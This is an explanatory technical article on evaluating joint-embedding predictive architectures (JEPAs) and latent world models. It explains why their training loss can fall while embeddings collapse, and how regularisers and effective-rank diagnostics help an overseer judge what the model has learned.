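# How to tell what a model has learned when it is trained only to predict embeddings

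## What is a model trained in latent space, and what must an overseer find out?

A model trained in latent space is a neural network that learns by predicting embeddings instead of words or pixels. An embedding, also called a latent, is the list of numbers that a network computes to represent an input such as a photograph or a second of video. The latent space is the set of all such lists. Most such models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Researchers have since built JEPAs for images, video, sound and laser scans from self-driving cars. Many newer JEPAs are latent world models, which predict how embeddings change over time, usually in response to an action. A robot or vehicle can use those predictions to plan.

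This way of training makes it hard to tell what a model has learned. Anyone can check a language model's guess at the next word against the actual text. A JEPA instead predicts a list of numbers, and the list it has to match also comes from a network, usually one that is changing during training. The training loss (the error score that training reduces) therefore measures agreement between two parts of one system. An overseer (whoever must decide whether the system is fit to use) needs to know whether the model has captured the intended structure, meaning the facts, dynamics and distinctions that its developers want it to represent and use.

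### One training step

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of a car with the hood visible and the wheels covered. The encoder, a neural network, turns the visible part of the picture (the context) into an embedding. A second network, the target encoder, turns the hidden part (the target) into another embedding. The predictor uses the context's embedding to predict the target's. The training procedure then measures the distance between the prediction and the target's embedding, and adjusts the weights of the encoder and the predictor to reduce that distance slightly.

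The model can predict the wheels well only if the embedding of the hood records that this is a car. Over millions of such steps, training pushes the encoder to record whatever in the context helps predict the rest of the scene.

Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left\| g_\phi\big(f_\theta(c(x))\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(t(x))\big) \right\|_2^2 .$$

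Here $x$ is a training example, $c(x)$ its context and $t(x)$ its target; $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder and $g_\phi$ the predictor. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training data. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the target embedding as a constant during each training step, so the step adjusts only the prediction. The target encoder is often a copy of the encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the encoder's weights $\theta$, so its outputs change gradually over training.

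Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained Meta's large video model in this way on more than a million hours of internet video. They cut each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and dropped some of them at random. The encoder processed what remained, and the predictor had to supply the embeddings of the missing blocks. (Their distance adds up absolute differences instead of squares.)

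Compare two more familiar objectives. A language model learns to give high probability to the next token, a word or a piece of one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t).$$

A pixel-reconstruction model receives a damaged image $\tilde x$ and learns to restore the original, using an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \left\| x - D(E(\tilde x)) \right\|_2^2 .$$

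In both formulas, the model's target, $w_{t+1}$ or $x$, comes from the dataset, so changing the network's weights cannot alter it. The JEPA target $f_{\bar\theta}(t(x))$ depends on weights that change during training, so the loss can fall either because the predictor has improved or because the targets have become easier to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would bring the loss to zero. Researchers call this failure complete collapse, and every JEPA that trains its own encoder needs a way to prevent it.

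### Why developers accept a moving target

The usual argument for predicting embeddings instead of pixels is that it avoids wasting training on details the model can't predict. Assran and colleagues note that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Pixel prediction penalizes a model for every misplaced blade. A model that predicts embeddings can leave out the grass, because the encoder can compute embeddings that don't depend on the blades.

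Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this argument in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They simulated a point moving on a plane, with a planner choosing its accelerations. The models received the point's position and velocity only indirectly, through a longer list of numbers that mixed features of this state with other functions of it and with random numbers unrelated to the action or the goal. One model learned to predict the embedding of the observation three steps ahead. The other had the same encoder and predictor plus a decoder, and learned to predict the observation itself. The researchers then planned with each model using the same search procedure and counted a run as a success if the point ended within 0.08 units of its goal.

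On short, easy tasks the two models did about equally well. The model that predicted observations fell behind as the tasks required more rounds of planning and as the random numbers had more influence, and the gap was widest on tasks of about 25 rounds.

The result supports the argument, though the set-up favours it. The researchers raised the "noise level" by giving the random numbers more weight in the reconstruction loss, which pushed one of the two models further towards an impossible task. The experiment shows what happens when noise dominates a reconstruction objective, but not how often real camera footage produces that condition.

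The same paper also contains a theory, and the theory puts a price on leaving things out. It concerns planning regret, the gap between the best available plan's chance of reaching the goal and the chosen plan's chance. Cui and colleagues derive an upper limit on that gap with two main parts. The first, the approximation error, is governed by

$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2(a),$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding and the $\sigma_i(a)$ are the singular values, in descending order, of a matrix that records how often each observation follows each other one under action $a$. Roughly, an embedding of $k$ numbers can preserve the $k$ strongest patterns in how the world responds to that action, and loses the rest. The second part, the sample error, grows with $k$, because a larger model needs more data to pin down. A small embedding is therefore easier to learn and may throw away transitions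 that the planner needs. The limit also loosens in proportion to the number of steps in the plan.

The guarantee applies to a loss with an extra term that penalises predicted embeddings for resembling those of unrelated observations. It therefore doesn't justify trusting a low prediction loss by itself. Cui and colleagues note that the prediction term alone would lead to collapse.

Some developers state the benefit more strongly than the evidence allows. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a robot planner that reconstructs nothing, and concludes from this that the encoder "only keeps what affects the next state". Training may not produce that result, because the loss does not prevent the encoder from keeping a predictable but irrelevant background or dropping a small object that rarely moves.

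Unpredictable details can also be important. For example, nobody can be certain whether the car ahead will turn left or right, but it matters a great deal. If a predictor outputs a single embedding and is trained with a squared-error loss, its best guess is the average of the possible outcomes, which may not correspond to any real outcome. Litman explains that LeCun's original proposal allowed for an extra input that selects among possible futures, but most of the models described here don't have one. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a probabilistic variant that researchers have so far verified only in theory and in toy experiments.

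### Planning with a latent world model

Speed is the other attraction, and it shows most clearly in planning. The standard small example is LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, designed to be as simple as a JEPA world model can be. Its encoder, with about 5 million parameters, turns a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels (some 150,000 values) into 192 numbers. Its predictor, with about 10 million, takes the embeddings of up to three recent frames together with an action and outputs the embedding of the next frame. There is no separate target encoder. One encoder produces both sides of the comparison, and the training procedure corrects both. The loss has two terms:

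$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWM}} = \left\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the actual one, $z_{t+1}$. The second term, SIGReg, is a regulariser that prevents collapse by pushing the whole batch of embeddings, $Z$, towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Its weight, $\lambda$, is usually 0.1. The model trains on one GPU in a few hours, which has made it convenient for later diagnostic studies.

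LeWM learns from recordings of frames and actions, with no reward and no stated task. The task arrives only when somebody wants the system to do something, and it arrives as a picture. The encoder computes an embedding $z_1$ of the present frame and an embedding $z_g$ of an image showing the desired outcome. For any proposed sequence of actions, the predictor computes the next embedding, then the one after that from its own output, and so on to the end of the sequence. The planning cost of the sequence is the squared distance between where the prediction ends and the goal:

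$$C = \left\|\hat z_H - z_g\right\|_2^2 ,$$

with $H$ the number of steps the plan looks ahead.

The system must then find actions that make this cost small. Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a form of guided trial and error. It draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores each one with the world model and keeps the best 30. It then fits a new Gaussian to those 30, draws 300 more sequences from it and repeats, for up to 30 rounds on the test task PushT (described below) and up to 10 on the others. The mean of the last distribution becomes the plan. The world model may therefore have to predict 9,000 futures to produce one plan. Each future covers five predictor steps, and each step stands for five actions in the simulator. The system carries out all 25 actions, observes the result and plans again. CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it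 works poorly when there are many actions to choose among.

A world model that had to draw every frame of those 9,000 futures would be slow. LeWM finishes a plan in under a second. Maes and colleagues measured this as up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder is an existing image network that its developers froze, and which represents each frame with about 200 times as many tokens. (Freezing the encoder also makes the targets stand still, although they remain whatever the frozen network makes of the image.)

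Research on LeWM repeatedly uses two simulated tasks. In PushT, an agent that can only push must move a T-shaped block to a goal position and angle. In TwoRoom, an agent, shown as a red dot, must go through the only door between two rooms to reach a point in the other room.

Cui and colleagues reran LeWM on PushT and TwoRoom, with 150 attempts at each. It succeeded in 90.7% of attempts at PushT and 84.7% at TwoRoom, which is odd because TwoRoom is much simpler.

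### Where such models stand in late 2026

Most of this work is still research, but some of it has been tested on real robots. After training V-JEPA 2 on video, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The combined model then planned grasping and pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories from which it had seen no data. It needed images of the goals, and for longer tasks a person also had to supply images of the intermediate goals.

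Robotics groups now use JEPAs in several ways. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) distinguishes systems that forecast future states in latent space, such as VLA-JEPA, from systems that only use a frozen JEPA encoder for visual features, such as JEPA-VLA. An overseer needs to know which kind a product uses, because in the second kind the JEPA's predictions may play no part in what the robot does. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains latent prediction jointly with a loss on actions, so the model can either act directly or propose actions and test them against its own predictions. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, this raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

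Driving is harder. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing JEPA world models on recorded street scenes. LeWM was quick but planned poorly, while DINO-WM and a related model planned well but needed over a minute per scene. Their own model compresses the embeddings of a frozen encoder and takes 0.8 seconds to roll out 256 candidate trajectories, but they still judged CEM too slow for a car. Their planner instead searches a fixed list of typical driving trajectories and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. With 8,192 trajectories on the list, it finished on average 2.8 metres from goals about 20 metres away. The goal in these tests was the camera image recorded a few seconds later, after the human driver had got there. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the world model, but a car on the road has no image from its destination to plan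 towards.

The largest commercial investment in the approach is in LeCun's own company, AMI, which builds world models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for AMI. How AMI will use its world models is unknown. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

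### What falls outside the subject

Some language models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. That reasoning is hard to read, which is a serious problem in itself, but developers still train these models on text, a target the network cannot alter. Other developers add a latent-prediction loss to an ordinary text loss. The overseer of such a hybrid still has at least one number with a fixed meaning, the text loss. LeWAM's recorded actions provide a similar fixed target, so LeWAM is closer to the hybrids than LeWM is.

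Pure latent prediction is mostly used for images and video. According to Litman, LeCun explains this by saying that language is already a compressed, discrete record of knowledge, so predicting it exactly wastes much less effort than predicting pixels.

A finished product can combine a model trained in latent space with one that produces text. Assran and colleagues, for example, also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the pair answers questions about videos in plain English. The words come from the language model and from the later training that joined the two. They do not make the encoder's representation of the video readable, and a fluent answer may depend as much on the language model as on the encoder.

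### The overseer's question, in three parts

An overseer must find out whether the embedding contains the right facts. In PushT these would include the position of the agent and the position and angle of the block. If two frames that differ only in the block's angle receive the same embedding, no later stage can recover the difference from it. A developer can list the relevant facts for a toy task in a minute, but nobody can write a complete list for a street scene. Since the encoder also discards most of its input by design, the overseer has to decide which missing facts would matter before looking for them.

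An overseer must find out whether the predictor changes those facts correctly. A push on one arm of the T should turn it, and a push through its centre should slide it along. In TwoRoom, an agent that walks into the wall should stay where it is. Even when an embedding records the present scene perfectly, the predictor can wrongly predict that the agent passes through the wall. Small errors also add up over a plan, because each step starts from the predictor's output for the step before.

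An overseer must find out whether the system uses the facts correctly when it decides what to do. The planners described above choose actions only to minimize one distance in latent space. Two points on opposite sides of the TwoRoom wall may have similar embeddings although the walk between them is long, and a planner that minimizes the distance will then head for the wall. The distance can also leave out something people care about. On the driving benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, their best model scored 86.5 for driving quality alone and 72.9 once the score included safety terms. Their planner had no instruction to drive safely and, as they note, only looked for the trajectory that ended nearest the goal image.

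A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others, as LeWM's weak results on TwoRoom show. Maes and colleagues trained probes, small models that read a known variable from frozen embeddings, to recover the agent's position. The probes recovered it from LeWM's embeddings at least as well as from those of PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model, yet PLDM reached the goal more often. Maes and colleagues conclude in one place that the problem must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the predictor or the planning procedure. In another, they suspect the regulariser, which may have spread a very simple world over too many dimensions and left the latent space poorly organised. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

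## Why can the training loss fall while the model learns nothing?

The training loss is the easiest signal for an overseer to get, because every run produces it without labels, a simulator or further experiments. But in a JEPA, the loss can reach its lowest possible value while the embeddings hold no information about the input.

### Zero loss from a constant encoder

Complete collapse is the simplest example. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers, $v$, for every image, so does its copy, the target encoder. The predictor then only has to return $v$, and for every training example

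$$\left\| g_\phi\big(f_\theta(c(x))\big) - f_{\bar\theta}(t(x)) \right\|_2^2 = \|v - v\|_2^2 = 0 .$$

A model that gives every frame the same embedding can predict the next embedding perfectly, so no model can have a lower prediction loss. A LeWM in this state would give the same embedding to a frame with the T-shaped block at its goal and a frame with the block in a far corner. The predicted result of every plan would then match the goal, and the planner would have no basis for choosing one push over another.

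Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings still differ but only within a few of the available directions. The form of the squared error explains how that can happen. It is a sum over the coordinates of the embedding,

$$\sum_j (\hat z_j - z_j)^2 ,$$

and the encoder can delete any term by making that coordinate constant. The largest savings come from whatever is hardest to predict. In a driving video, the position of a parked van adds almost nothing to the loss, while the position of a child on the kerb may add a lot. An encoder that stopped recording the child would score better for it. (An encoder can also reach zero loss by recording only which category a scene belongs to.)

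### A loss with no fixed unit

Collapse is the extreme case of a more general weakness. Take a model that works, divide all its embeddings by ten, and adjust the predictor to match:

$$f'(x) = \tfrac{1}{10} f(x), \qquad g'(z) = \tfrac{1}{10}\, g(10 z).$$

If the embeddings and the predictions are all divided by ten, every prediction error shrinks to a tenth of its former size and every squared error to a hundredth, so a loss of 0.5 becomes 0.005. The model has neither gained nor lost information, since multiplying the new embeddings by ten recovers the old ones. A probe with weights ten times as large reads out the same facts, and LeWM's planner picks the same actions, because the objective values of all candidate plans shrink by the same factor.

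A hundredfold fall in the loss may come from learning, from shrinkage of the embeddings, or from both. Dividing the error by the variance of the targets would correct for shrinkage, but the model could still lower the loss by leaving hard-to-predict information out of the embeddings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, prove a broader result. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, which may rotate the latent space, stretch it in some directions or mix its coordinates. Suppose the encoder $f$ and predictor $p$ reach zero loss, so that $p(f(x_c)) = f(x_t)$ for every context $x_c$ and target $x_t$. Define $f_A(x) = A f(x)$ and $p_A(z) = A\,p(A^{-1}z)$. Then

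$$p_A\big(f_A(x_c)\big) = A\,p\big(A^{-1}A f(x_c)\big) = A\,p\big(f(x_c)\big) = A f(x_t) = f_A(x_t),$$

and the new pair has zero loss as well. One perfect solution therefore comes with infinitely many others, and the prediction loss gives no ground for choosing among them. When the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is above zero, the change of coordinates alters it, but only within limits:

$$\sigma_{\min}(A)^2\,\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_A \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(A)^2\,\mathcal{L},$$

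where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $A$ stretches any direction. For the tenfold shrinkage both factors are 1/10, which gives exactly one hundredth. For a pure rotation both are 1, and the loss stays the same.

A linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate for such a change, but a planner that measures distance in latent space can't. Suppose $A$ stretches the direction that records the block's angle in PushT by a factor of a hundred. The prediction loss stays at zero, but differences in angle now count ten thousand times as much in the squared distance to the goal. The planner will choose its pushes almost entirely by angle and neglect the block's position.

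Zhang and colleagues also checked how much real models differ in this way. They trained separate JEPAs on photographs of the same toy objects from viewpoints 160 degrees apart, then fitted a single linear map from one latent space to the other. On objects held out from the fit, the map accounted for 89% of the variance, so the two models had learned much the same content in different coordinates.

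The same study shows how comparing squared errors can mislead when embeddings have no common unit. For models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average squared error of the map was 0.66 between two encoders trained with a method called DINO and 13.5 between two trained with another, SimCLR. The error was about twenty times lower for DINO, but the map explained less of the variance, 28% compared with 44% for SimCLR. Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in the size and spread of the embeddings.

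### How training keeps embeddings apart

The oldest defence against collapse in JEPAs changes the training procedure and leaves the loss alone. It combines the stop-gradient with a slowly updated target encoder. After each step, the procedure moves the target encoder's weights a little way towards the encoder's:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta .$$

Zhang and colleagues start with $\tau = 0.996$. At that value, the target encoder's weights move 0.4% of the way toward the encoder's weights at each step. They would need about 170 steps to get halfway there if the encoder's weights stayed fixed.

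The stop-gradient prevents training from reducing the error by moving the target toward the prediction. But the constant solution still has zero loss, and once a model reaches it, there is no gradient to move it away. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) objects that preventing collapse through the training procedure instead of the objective "looks like a hack".

Using a slowly updated target encoder is a hack, but it has a good record of preventing collapse. In *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), JEPAs trained this way on recordings of brain activity never set off the alarms for collapse. Balestriero and LeCun point out that removing the predictor and the target encoder from earlier image JEPAs leaves encoders that perform at chance. The protection can take time to work, though. *GeoJEPA* (2025) reproduces an example from a JEPA for tabular data,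 in which the model collapses early in training and recovers before it converges. Someone who saw only the low early loss might mistake the collapse for quick progress.

A different approach adds a penalty to the loss, so that a collapsed encoder no longer scores well. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun published in 2022, uses two penalties on each batch of embeddings:

$$V = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\; 1-\mathrm{std}(z_j)\big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2 ,$$

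where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The variance penalty $V$ rises whenever a coordinate's standard deviation across the batch drops below 1. A constant encoder has a standard deviation of zero everywhere and pays the full price. The covariance penalty $C$ rises when two coordinates vary together, so the encoder can't satisfy $V$ by copying one useful number into every position. The variance penalty also supplies some of the missing unit, since an encoder that shrinks its embeddings below a spread of 1 now pays for it.

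The variance and covariance penalties can both be zero even when the embeddings leave most of the space empty. Balestriero and LeCun construct an example in the shape of an X. Each embedding has two numbers, and the second is equal to the first or to its negative, with equal probability. Each number can have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is zero, so both penalties vanish even though all the embeddings lie on two crossed lines.

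SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWM, is their answer. Comparing the whole cloud of embeddings with an even Gaussian directly, in hundreds of dimensions, would be very expensive, so SIGReg works through one-dimensional shadows of the cloud:

1. It draws a set of random directions. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024.
2. It projects every embedding in the batch onto one direction $a$, which leaves a single number per input.
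3. It compares the distribution of those numbers with the standard bell curve, using a test that the statisticians Epps and Pulley published in 1983.
4. It repeats the test for every direction and averages the results. That average is the penalty.

The test compares two functions of a frequency $t$:

$$\mathrm{EP}(a) = N\int \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t\, a^\top z_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 w(t)\,dt ,$$

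where $N$ is the batch size and $w(t)$ a weight that fades as $t$ moves away from zero. The sum describes the actual embeddings, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ describes the bell curve. If every embedding is the same, the sum has size 1 at every frequency, while the bell curve's value drops quickly towards zero, and the penalty is large. The method rests on a theorem: if two clouds of points cast the same shadow in every direction, they are the same cloud.

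SIGReg can't test every direction, but it draws new ones at each training step, so it covers more of them as training continues. In one trial, Balestriero and LeCun took Gaussian points in 512 dimensions, bent them into the X in two of those dimensions, and let the penalty move the points. The penalty unfolded the X with only 16 directions per step.

They chose this shape because they could prove that, for a given total spread, it minimises the worst-case error of simple probes when the probes' targets aren't known in advance. It also removes most of the freedom that Zhang and colleagues describe. Stretching a round cloud makes it an ellipse, which SIGReg penalises, while rotating it changes neither its shape nor the distances a planner uses. SIGReg controls the distribution of the embeddings, but not which facts about the scene produce that distribution.

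### Drive and decay

These defences work most of the time, and for years developers chose among them by trial and error. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, offer a theory of when an encoder near collapse will escape. They simplify the encoder, predictor and target encoder to matrices and ask what happens to a very small embedding. Along each direction, let $w$ be the strength of the encoder's response and $w_a$ that of the target encoder. Then

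$$\dot w = -\sigma w + \gamma w_a, \qquad \dot w_a = \beta\,(w - w_a),$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The decay, $\sigma$, arises because the predictor's output adds to the squared error in proportion to its own squared size, and shrinking the embedding reduces that cost. The drive, $\gamma$, arises because the prediction has to match a target that varies with the input. The last quantity, $\beta$, is the speed at which the target encoder follows.

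Everything then depends on the ratio $\mu = \gamma/\sigma$. The growth rates $\lambda$ of the system solve

$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0 .$$

If $\mu$ is above 1, the last term is negative, so one solution is positive and the response grows, and the model starts to learn something along that direction. If $\mu$ is below 1, the response decays. The phase boundary between learning and collapse is $\mu = 1$. Escaping collapse can raise the loss for a while, because the same relative error adds more to the loss when the embeddings are larger.

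The speed $\beta$ multiplies the last term without changing its sign, so in this model, updating the target encoder slowly affects how fast learning or collapse happens, but not which of the two happens. VICReg and SIGReg offset part of the decay, which allows learning in some cases that would otherwise end in collapse. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, has the opposite effect. Doubling the predictor's starting weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, so $\mu$ halves.

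De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the theory on three public datasets, with more than 800 configurations of a small JEPA for tabular data. They varied the predictor's starting scale and the share of each row that the encoder could see, then measured how well a linear probe classified the rows from the frozen embeddings. The probe's performance dropped near the predicted boundary. The number of directions with $\mu$ above 1 also predicted the effective rank of the trained embeddings, which measures how many directions they use. The correlation was about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

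Their results also include the loss. Each cell below gives the final loss, then the test accuracy, which they rescaled within each dataset before averaging.

| Predictor's starting scale | Small share visible | Medium share visible | Large share visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.018 / 0.51 | 0.180 / 0.74 | 0.098 / 0.87 |
| Medium | 0.015 / 0.43 | 0.025 / 0.60 | 0.069 / 0.79 |
| High | 0.017 / 0.47 | 0.017 / 0.51 | 0.031 / 0.59 |

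The group with the lowest loss had the lowest accuracy, so choosing a configuration by its loss would have meant choosing the worst one. The most accurate group had a loss more than six times as high. In a related test with a transformer (a more powerful type of network), the standard model finished with a loss of 0.000 and 28.2% accuracy, while a version whose predictor started out nearly copying its input finished with a loss of 0.457 and 43.3% accuracy.

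The theory is proved only for linear networks close to collapse at the start of training, and De Melo Costa and colleagues present its extension to images as an empirical prediction. In short trial runs on ImageNet, starting the predictor near copying raised a standard image JEPA's accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%, while adding SIGReg raised it to 29.2%. These results fit the theory but don't confirm each step of it. A ratio above 1 also doesn't measure quality, since the most accurate group in the table did not have the highest ratios. A model that escapes collapse at the start can still collapse later.

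### Two collapses

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that without its regulariser, LeWM's prediction error five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths, on all four of their tasks. Planning success also fell on all four, from 92% to 2% on PushT, from 88% to 40% on TwoRoom, from 55.6% to 18% on Reacher (where a jointed arm has to reach a goal pose), and from 74% to 48% on Cube (where the goal is to move a block).

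Shrinkage alone can't explain this, because a planner needs only the order of the costs, which uniform scaling preserves. The embeddings must have lost distinctions that the planner relied on. Min and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, since most of the figures come from one set of 50 attempts. That hardly matters for PushT, but the Cube result is harder to interpret. A 48% success rate with a collapsed model may mean that some useful differences survived, or that poor plans often succeed at that task. A run with random actions would help distinguish between these explanations.

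LeWM without its regulariser is a deliberately broken model, but Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, describe a collapse in a model with the usual protections of a stop-gradient and a slowly updated target encoder. They trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 English sentences, hiding parts of each input.

Their explanation begins with ambiguity. A gap in a sentence such as "She put the ___ on the table" has many good completions, and the predictor's best guess is again the average of their embeddings. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

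$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big\|\hat z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{context}]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid \text{context})\big].$$

A better predictor can reduce only the part of the loss that measures its distance from the average embedding of the possible completions. The rest is the variance among those embeddings, which the encoder can reduce by giving "book", "baby" and "bill" nearly the same embedding. A model trained to predict the words themselves cannot lower its loss this way.

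Dinh and Vo tracked predictability by testing how well the context's embedding identified the right target among about 2,000 candidates. Perfect identification would have scored about 7.6 nats (a unit of information). The text model never scored above 0.35 on held-out sentences, while the image model kept improving. For thousands of steps nothing else seemed wrong, and the text model's losses fell on both training and held-out sentences. Then, at step 9,340, the held-out loss rose sharply. The effective rank of the held-out embeddings, which had been steady at about 4.7, jumped briefly and then fell to 1.57. Dinh and Vo describe the training loss after this point as erratic in one passage and decreasing in another. The estimated variance among completions also fell by about a factor of ten. Without the collapse in rank, that drop would have looked like a decrease in ambiguity.

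In a separate test after pretraining on 3 million sentences, the text JEPA scored at chance on both tasks, with 50.0% at telling positive from negative film reviews and 33.3% at a three-way judgment of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a 2018 model that predicts the missing words themselves, scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

The collapse recurred in five runs on different samples of text, so it was not bad luck. It is less certain that ambiguity caused it. Dinh and Vo chose a learning schedule that made the collapse slow enough to observe, and other schedules brought it on sooner. The stall before the collapse is also only suggestive evidence. Their best evidence is a comparison using BYOL, an older method that also has a slowly updated target. BYOL scored 50.2% on the film reviews when they hid words, and 61.8% when they replaced words with plausible alternatives, which leaves fewer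 gaps to guess at.

### When the loss does track quality

Some developers do report a useful loss. Balestriero and LeCun trained many image models with LeJEPA, which combines a prediction loss with SIGReg:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeJEPA}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

LeJEPA varied the learning rate, the weight decay, the length of training and $\lambda$, and compared each model's training loss with the accuracy of a linear probe that classified images from its frozen embeddings. Ranking the models from lowest to highest loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%. Dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to nearly 99%. The paper contrasts this with other recent JEPAs, whose losses correlate poorly with performance and may not even fall steadily.

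The result makes sense because the SIGReg term rises when a model shrinks or flattens its embeddings, which keeps the model from lowering the combined loss much that way. The claim therefore applies to the combined loss, not to the prediction term alone. The loss has to be corrected for $\lambda$ because changing $\lambda$ changes the loss even when the embeddings are identical. The 85% is the safer guide to what an overseer without labels could expect, because the exponent 0.4 is the value that best matched measured accuracy. That accuracy was for image classification, and a model can classify photographs well without recording a block's angle or predicting the effect of a push.

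Freezing the target encoder also makes the loss informative. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the usual JEPA loss "typically uninformative of representation quality", because the encoder and target encoder change together. They trained a target encoder to reconstruct pixels, froze it, and then trained a second encoder to predict its embeddings. Across checkpoints of the second encoder, the loss accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy on downstream tasks. However, losses measured against different target encoders are not comparable, and Li and colleagues found that a target encoder's own loss did not predict the quality of the encoder trained on it.

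Both of these results come from comparing models or checkpoints with one another, but an overseer may also need to know whether a single model is still improving during training. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested this for a reduced version of LeJEPA on synthetic images. Software generated each image from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, so Kakati could check how accurately a linear readout recovered them at every saved checkpoint. In nine of ten runs, the readouts improved, then abruptly got worse and never returned to their peak, while the loss kept falling. Whenever this decline occurred, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came after it. Choosing that checkpoint lowered $R^2$, the share of variation that the readout explains, by a median of 0.21, which was no better than taking the last checkpoint.

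Kakati's default gave SIGReg less weight than Balestriero and LeCun recommend. At the recommended weight, three of ten runs still declined while the loss fell. The encoders were small and the images artificial, so nobody knows how common the problem is in large models trained on photographs. The factors may also have survived in a form the readouts could not recover, although more flexible readouts declined as well.

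Ten models that learned to reconstruct the pixels of the same images, and so had a fixed target, showed no such decline. The decline also disappeared when Kakati kept the original kind of loss but let the shape differ somewhat between the two images in each training pair.

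## How is collapse measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Developers also examine the embeddings directly, because the loss can be low even when the embeddings have collapsed. They run a few thousand inputs through the encoder and count the directions in which the embeddings vary. This takes minutes and needs no labels. *PEIRA* (2026), which introduces a related training method, calls this count the standard diagnostic.

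### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction that has any variation, so rounding errors alone can give a collapsed model's embeddings full rank. Effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli defined in 2007, weights each direction by how far the embeddings spread along it.

Put the embeddings of $N$ inputs into a matrix $Z$ with one row per input and $d$ columns. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure the spread along perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate:

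$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(Z) = e^{H}.$$

The entropy is greatest when all shares are equal, and the exponential turns it back into a number of directions. In four dimensions:

| Shares | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |

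The ordinary rank in the last row is still 4, although almost all the spread lies along one line.

Dividing every embedding by ten leaves effective rank unchanged, which makes it easier to compare than the loss but also means it can miss a collapse. Suppose a model gives every image nearly the same embedding, with tiny random differences. If the developer subtracts the average embedding, as *IConE* (2026) does, only those differences remain, and they may point in every direction and produce a high effective rank. Without the subtraction, the shared average dominates and the effective rank is close to 1. A developer who subtracts the average should therefore also report the total variance, as *GOLeWM* (2026) does.

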